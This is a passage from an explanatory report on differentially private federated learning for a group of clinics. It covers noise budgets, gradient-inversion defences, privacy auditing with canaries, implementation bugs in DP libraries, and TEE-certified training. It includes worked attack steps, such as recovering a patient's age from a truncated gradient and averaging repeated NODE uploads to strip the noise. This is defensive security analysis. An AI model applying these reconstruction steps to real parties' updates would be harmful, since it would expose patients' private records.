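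| 20 parameters, ε = 1, joint noise | 58 | 0.00016 | All, but the largest only slightly |
| 1,000 parameters, ε = 1, separate noise | 29 | 0.017 | None |

With 1,000 parameters and joint noise, the largest clinic would gain from joining only if ε were above about 7. The table assumes that all clinics have similar patients and that their records vary as much as the clipping bound allows. Both assumptions make joining look better. If the records vary less, each clinic's own model is better than these figures indicate.

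For party-level DP, Rangwala and colleagues give a rough ratio of signal to noise,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a\,m}{d}},$$

where $m$ is the number of equally weighted parties, $d$ the number of trained parameters, $\sigma$ the noise multiplier, and $a$ a measure of how well the parties' updates agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. With unequal weights, the effective number of parties replaces $m$. For 96 parties and 66 parameters, the square root is 1.2 if the updates agree perfectly. For ten clinics it is 0.39, and proportional weights lower it to 0.22. Even a very small final layer would therefore be hard for the clinics to train with party-level DP.

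Neural networks do not follow these formulas closely, so the clinics should next run a trial on public or synthetic data, divided into parties of the planned sizes. They should train all four kinds of model, tune each separately, and repeat every run at least five times, recording results for each clinic and for rare outcomes. Using other data for the trial also protects privacy, because choosing settings by their results on the real records reveals information about those records that the stated ε usually leaves out. The clinics should also allow for longer computing times. In Tertulino's experiment, clipping every record's gradient separately made training take four times as long.

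## Testing whether the protection works

A party can't judge its privacy protection from the model's accuracy, because too little noise usually makes the model more accurate. It has to test the protection separately, and the method depends on whether the protection comes with a proof.

### Defences without a guarantee

Many defences make gradients harder to invert without limiting what an observer could learn from them. For example, a party can send only the largest entries of its gradient, round the entries to a few bits, add a little noise, or take more local steps before it uploads. These defences often fail against newer attacks. Rounding defeated an earlier attack on text but hardly affected the newer TIGER attack. Local steps that defeated single-step matching did not stop the surrogate methods.

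An attacker who knows the defence can also adapt to it. In the earlier example of recovery by division, a 64-year-old patient's age, temperature and length of stay produced the weight gradient (−16, −9.55, −1.25). Suppose the clinic sends only the two largest entries, −16 and −9.55. The standard attack fails because the server no longer has the bias gradient to divide by. But dividing the first entry by the second still gives the ratio of age to temperature, 1.675. If the temperature is between 36 and 40 °C, the patient is between 60 and 67 years old.

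*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) treats each of these defences as a function applied to the gradient $g$, and gives conditions under which training still converges and inversion fails. It also proposes a new defence, NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to $g$ and scales that noise to keep the angle between the true and altered gradients constant. When the cosine of that angle is 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient.

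The test of NODE used three simulated parties, batches of 16 images, one local step per round and a network that is especially easy to attack. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 photographs. Similarity is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and near 0 for an unrelated image. The third column is for Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack, and the last is for CI-Net, a newer attack that uses an image-generating network.

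| Defence | Accuracy | Similarity, gradient matching | Similarity, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Discarding 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Noise at scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Noise at scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A failed reconstruction shows only that one attack failed, and another may succeed. Discarding 90% of the entries looks safe if gradient matching is the only attack tried. On chest X-rays, Soteria, a defence that masks part of the last layer's gradient, kept the similarity between reconstructed and original images below 0.04 for three attacks. A fourth attack, CI-Net, reached 0.96, about the same as with no defence.

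NODE did best overall, but Ren and Zhang tested it against five existing attacks without adapting any of them to it. Their proof that inversion fails also assumes that the attacker looks for a record whose gradient matches the altered one exactly. An attacker who knew about the noise would not look for an exact match. If a party sent nearly the same gradient 100 times with fresh noise, for example late in training, the attacker could average the uploads. This would cut the noise to a tenth and raise the cosine between the upload and the true gradient from 0.1 to 0.71. In Ren and Zhang's own tests, the CI-Net attack reached a similarity of 0.96 at a cosine of 0.7.

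An attacker may already have a patient's record and want to know only whether it was in the batch, which doesn't require reconstructing anything. In a network with 11 million parameters, NODE's noise changes the cosine between the record's gradient and the upload by only about 0.0003. If the record were one of 16 in the batch with unrelated gradients, it would contribute about 0.025 to that cosine, so the attacker could easily detect it.

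Ren and Zhang also state that NODE gives the same differential privacy as ordinary calibrated noise, under a condition on the size of the gradients. This can't be right, because the altered gradient is always longer than the true one by the same known factor, so the server can calculate the true gradient's exact length. If replacing one record changes that length, the two datasets can never produce the same output, and the privacy guarantee fails for every finite $\varepsilon$ and every $\delta$ below 1.

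The claim about convergence is sounder. NODE's noise shrinks with the gradient, so for strongly convex losses training reaches the same minimum as without the defence. But with a cosine of 0.1, the theorem allows a learning rate only a hundredth of that allowed for plain gradient descent, so training could take many more rounds.

### Measuring privacy loss with planted records

DP limits how well anyone can detect a record, so an auditor can test a DP guarantee by planting a record and trying to detect it. Auditors call such a record a canary. They train the model many times, half of the time with the canary, and apply a test that guesses whether the canary was there. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it that the test flags. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP, $\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$,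 and therefore

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the ten clinics' software comes with a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the test flags 300 of the models with the canary and 50 of those without. The true positive rate (TPR) is therefore 30% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 5%, which gives an estimate for $\varepsilon$ of $\ln(30/5)$, or 1.79. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the TPR, 27.2%, and the upper end for the FPR, 6.5%. The result is about 1.4, so with 95% confidence $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.4 and the guarantee is false. The same result would be consistent with a guarantee of $\varepsilon=4$ but would not prove it.

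DP must hold for every possible dataset, so the auditor can test it on made-up records, and a violation on those records disproves the guarantee. Clinics with a small model could do thousands of these test runs, but that many would take far too long for large models and live federated systems.

### Auditing in a single run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, plant many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and scores how strongly the model seems to reflect each canary. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest. If $\delta=0$, each guess is right with probability at most

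$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$. If 150 of 200 guesses are right, the observed rate of 75% corresponds to $\varepsilon=1.10$, and allowing for chance lowers the bound to about 0.82. A small $\delta$ barely changes this.

The canaries share one training run, so their scores are not independent. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes an auditing toolkit, warns that simple confidence intervals assume independence. Steinke and colleagues proved that their bound holds even when the scores are dependent. On a CIFAR-10 model with a proved upper bound of 4 on $\varepsilon$, an auditor who saw every intermediate model got a lower bound of 1.8.

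*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) tests party-level DP with canaries that are artificial parties instead of records. Each canary always sends the same random update, scaled to the clipping bound. In a model with $d$ parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any unrelated vector, and the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. If the canaries' cosines with the trained model are clearly higher than chance would give, the model has retained their updates. The auditor fits a bell curve to the cosines and calculates $\varepsilon$ from the distance between that curve and the one expected by chance. The test needs only averages and models, so it also works under secure aggregation.

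Adding 1,000 artificial parties to 341,000 real ones lowered the accuracy of a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters by at most 0.1 percentage points. If ten clinics added 1,000 artificial parties, the artificial updates would outweigh their own, but the clinics could plant canary records instead.

| Noise multiplier | Proved ε | Estimated ε, observer of every round | Estimated ε, final model only |
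|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.050 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.099 | 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 0.232 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

Andrew and colleagues stress that these are estimates and not formal bounds. One of them, 382, is higher than the proved limit of 300.

### Why measured and proved values differ

When the measured privacy loss is far below the proved limit, the proof may be loose, meaning the real loss is smaller than the limit, or the test may be too weak to detect the real loss.

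Both may contribute to the gap in the last row of the table, where the proved value is 30 and the estimate for an observer of every round is 2.7. The proof assumes an observer who knows which round a party took part in, and to whom the party's update stands out by 4.3 standard deviations of the noise. The test instead took each canary's highest score over all 2,048 rounds. Chance alone typically produces a highest score of about 3.4 standard deviations. The test is therefore weak for an observer who knows the round, while the proof is loose for one who doesn't. The ten clinics take part in every round, so they should rely on the proof.

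The first row is a clearer example of a weak test. Without noise there is no guarantee, yet the estimate from the final model was only 4.6. An auditor can check for this weakness by repeating the audit with the noise switched off. If the result hardly changes, the test is too weak to support any conclusion about the noise.

Low values of $\varepsilon$ are especially hard to confirm. If Gaussian noise gives exactly $\varepsilon=1$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$, the best possible test detects only 8.5% of canaries at a 5% false-alarm rate. The logarithm of the ratio of these rates gives an estimate of only 0.53 for $\varepsilon$, and with 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without, the lower bound is barely above zero. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), four kinds of canary likewise gave one-run bounds close to zero at a proved $\varepsilon$ of 1. Even at a proved $\varepsilon$ of 10,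 two versions of the paper's own canaries gave average bounds of only 0.72 and 0.98, and the results varied widely between runs.

Auditors can get a tighter estimate of $\varepsilon$ from the same scores if they know the scores' distribution. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, detection rates of 8.5% and 5% put the centres 0.27 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=1$ instead of 0.53. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses this bell-curve shape instead of turning each score into a yes-or-no guess, and reports tighter audits. The paper conjectures that the shape is central to one-run audits, so an auditor should first check that the scores follow it.

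Better canaries also help audits detect leakage. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the pixels of canary images to make them easier to detect. Audits that use canaries resembling ordinary records can miss much of the leakage. *Beyond Membership* (2025) found that the results of such audits also depend on the learning rate, the clipping bound and the number of training steps, while audits that inserted canaries directly as gradients were much less sensitive to clipping.

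### Errors that void a guarantee

A correct privacy proof offers no assurance if the software doesn't implement the algorithm that was proven private. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, using the same random numbers both times. It checks whether the data, before noise is added, differ by more than the declared sensitivity, and whether anything else differs that should not depend on the records. This takes far less computing than a statistical audit and locates the error. They stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more.

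Some of the errors they found could easily occur in the clinics' system.

- Opacus, a library for private training, calculated a divisor from the number of records, although the type of guarantee it used treats that number as private. If the clinics did this, removing one record would also change the divisor. Their average gradient could then move by as much as $2G/10{,}000$ instead of $G/10{,}000$, so noise set for the smaller figure would be only half of what they need. Averaging weights calculated from private counts or from each clinic's results cause similar problems. The clinics can fix the weights in advance, or publish the counts and protect against replacement only.
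- Diffprivlib built its list of possible labels from the data, so the list could reveal that someone had a rare diagnosis.
- MOSTLY AI's software used two noisy procedures on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one.
- Many libraries mishandled missing or infinite values, which can pass through clipping unchanged.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy.

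An audit can also fail to detect that the protection covers the wrong unit. In Tertulino's study, one patient could influence dozens of synthetic training rows. An audit using a single-row canary might pass even though the patient had little protection. The auditor should plant a canary containing everything that one patient could contribute.

Training runs left out of the privacy accounting also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the clinics try ten learning rates on their real records, with 100 rounds and enough noise for $\varepsilon=1$ each time, and report only the best run. All ten runs count towards the privacy loss because the clinics have seen the averages from each one. The total $\rho$ is ten times 0.0208, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 3.3.

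The random numbers can be faulty as well. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, and the last ones can reveal the value under the noise. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds noise to a count that is either 0 or 10. If the result is 0.123, the count must have been 0. Starting from 10, the noise would have to be near −9.88, where the computer keeps only two decimal places, so the result could be 0.12 but not 0.123. Programs can avoid this by adding whole-number noise to whole numbers, which also suits secure aggregation.

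This problem affects systems in wide use. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, reverse-engineered the software Apple uses to collect usage data from its devices. Every mechanism they tested that relied on floating-point noise failed to meet its stated guarantee. They also found configurations that switched off the noise each device should add. In total, five of nine mechanisms violated DP, and these accounted for 68% of the data collection in a recent version of macOS and 87% in an earlier one. Apple has not published the code, so outsiders could not easily have checked it.

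### Attested training

Even if the published code is correct, an operator may run something else. Less noise gives a more accurate model, so the operator has a reason to cheat. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that certifies a training run. A TEE on an ordinary processor keeps the model and adds the noise at every step, while a faster graphics processor outside the TEE computes and clips the gradients. Those gradients can't be trusted, so the TEE recomputes a random 10% of the steps. It decides whether to check a step, and reveals the noise, only after it has received the gradient. If all the checks pass, it issues a certificate for the finished model.

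If each cheated step has a 10% chance of being caught, an operator who cheats in 50 steps escapes detection with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. On language tasks, the system took 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary private training, while training entirely inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

Rare cheating is much harder to catch. A single false step goes undetected 90% of the time, and if there are five, all five go undetected 59% of the time. Ge and colleagues found that 50 false steps aimed at improving the model gained at most about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy and caused no measurable increase in membership leakage. But an operator who wanted to expose one person could do much more harm. With 10,000 records and one false step in 100, $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of about 2,000 under Ge and colleagues' worst-case formula. The ten clinics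 could avoid this risk by running every step inside the TEE, since their model is small enough.

In Ge and colleagues' system, one operator holds all the data. In federated training, a TEE at the server could clip the records' gradients and add the noise, as in Google's new keyboard system. If the clinics clip their own gradients and add noise jointly, each clinic needs its own TEE. In either case, the certificate shows which program ran, but not that the program is correct or that the records are genuine. If the program contained the Opacus error, for example, the TEE would certify a run with the wrong noise.

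### What to ask for before joining

Before it joins, a party should ask to see:

- the guarantee in full, with the protected unit, whether it covers replacement or removal, the total $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ including tuning runs, and which observers it covers;
- the calculation of the noise, from the averaging weights, clipping bound and number of rounds, with a proof for the algorithm that will actually run;
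- the code, the source of its random numbers, and the results of running it on datasets that differ by one protected unit;
- an audit in which the auditor sees everything another party or the server would see, with its confidence level and the result of the same audit without noise;
- for any defence without a guarantee, tests by attackers who know how it works;
- a certificate for each run, if the party doesn't trust whoever adds the noise, and the share of steps that the TEE checks.
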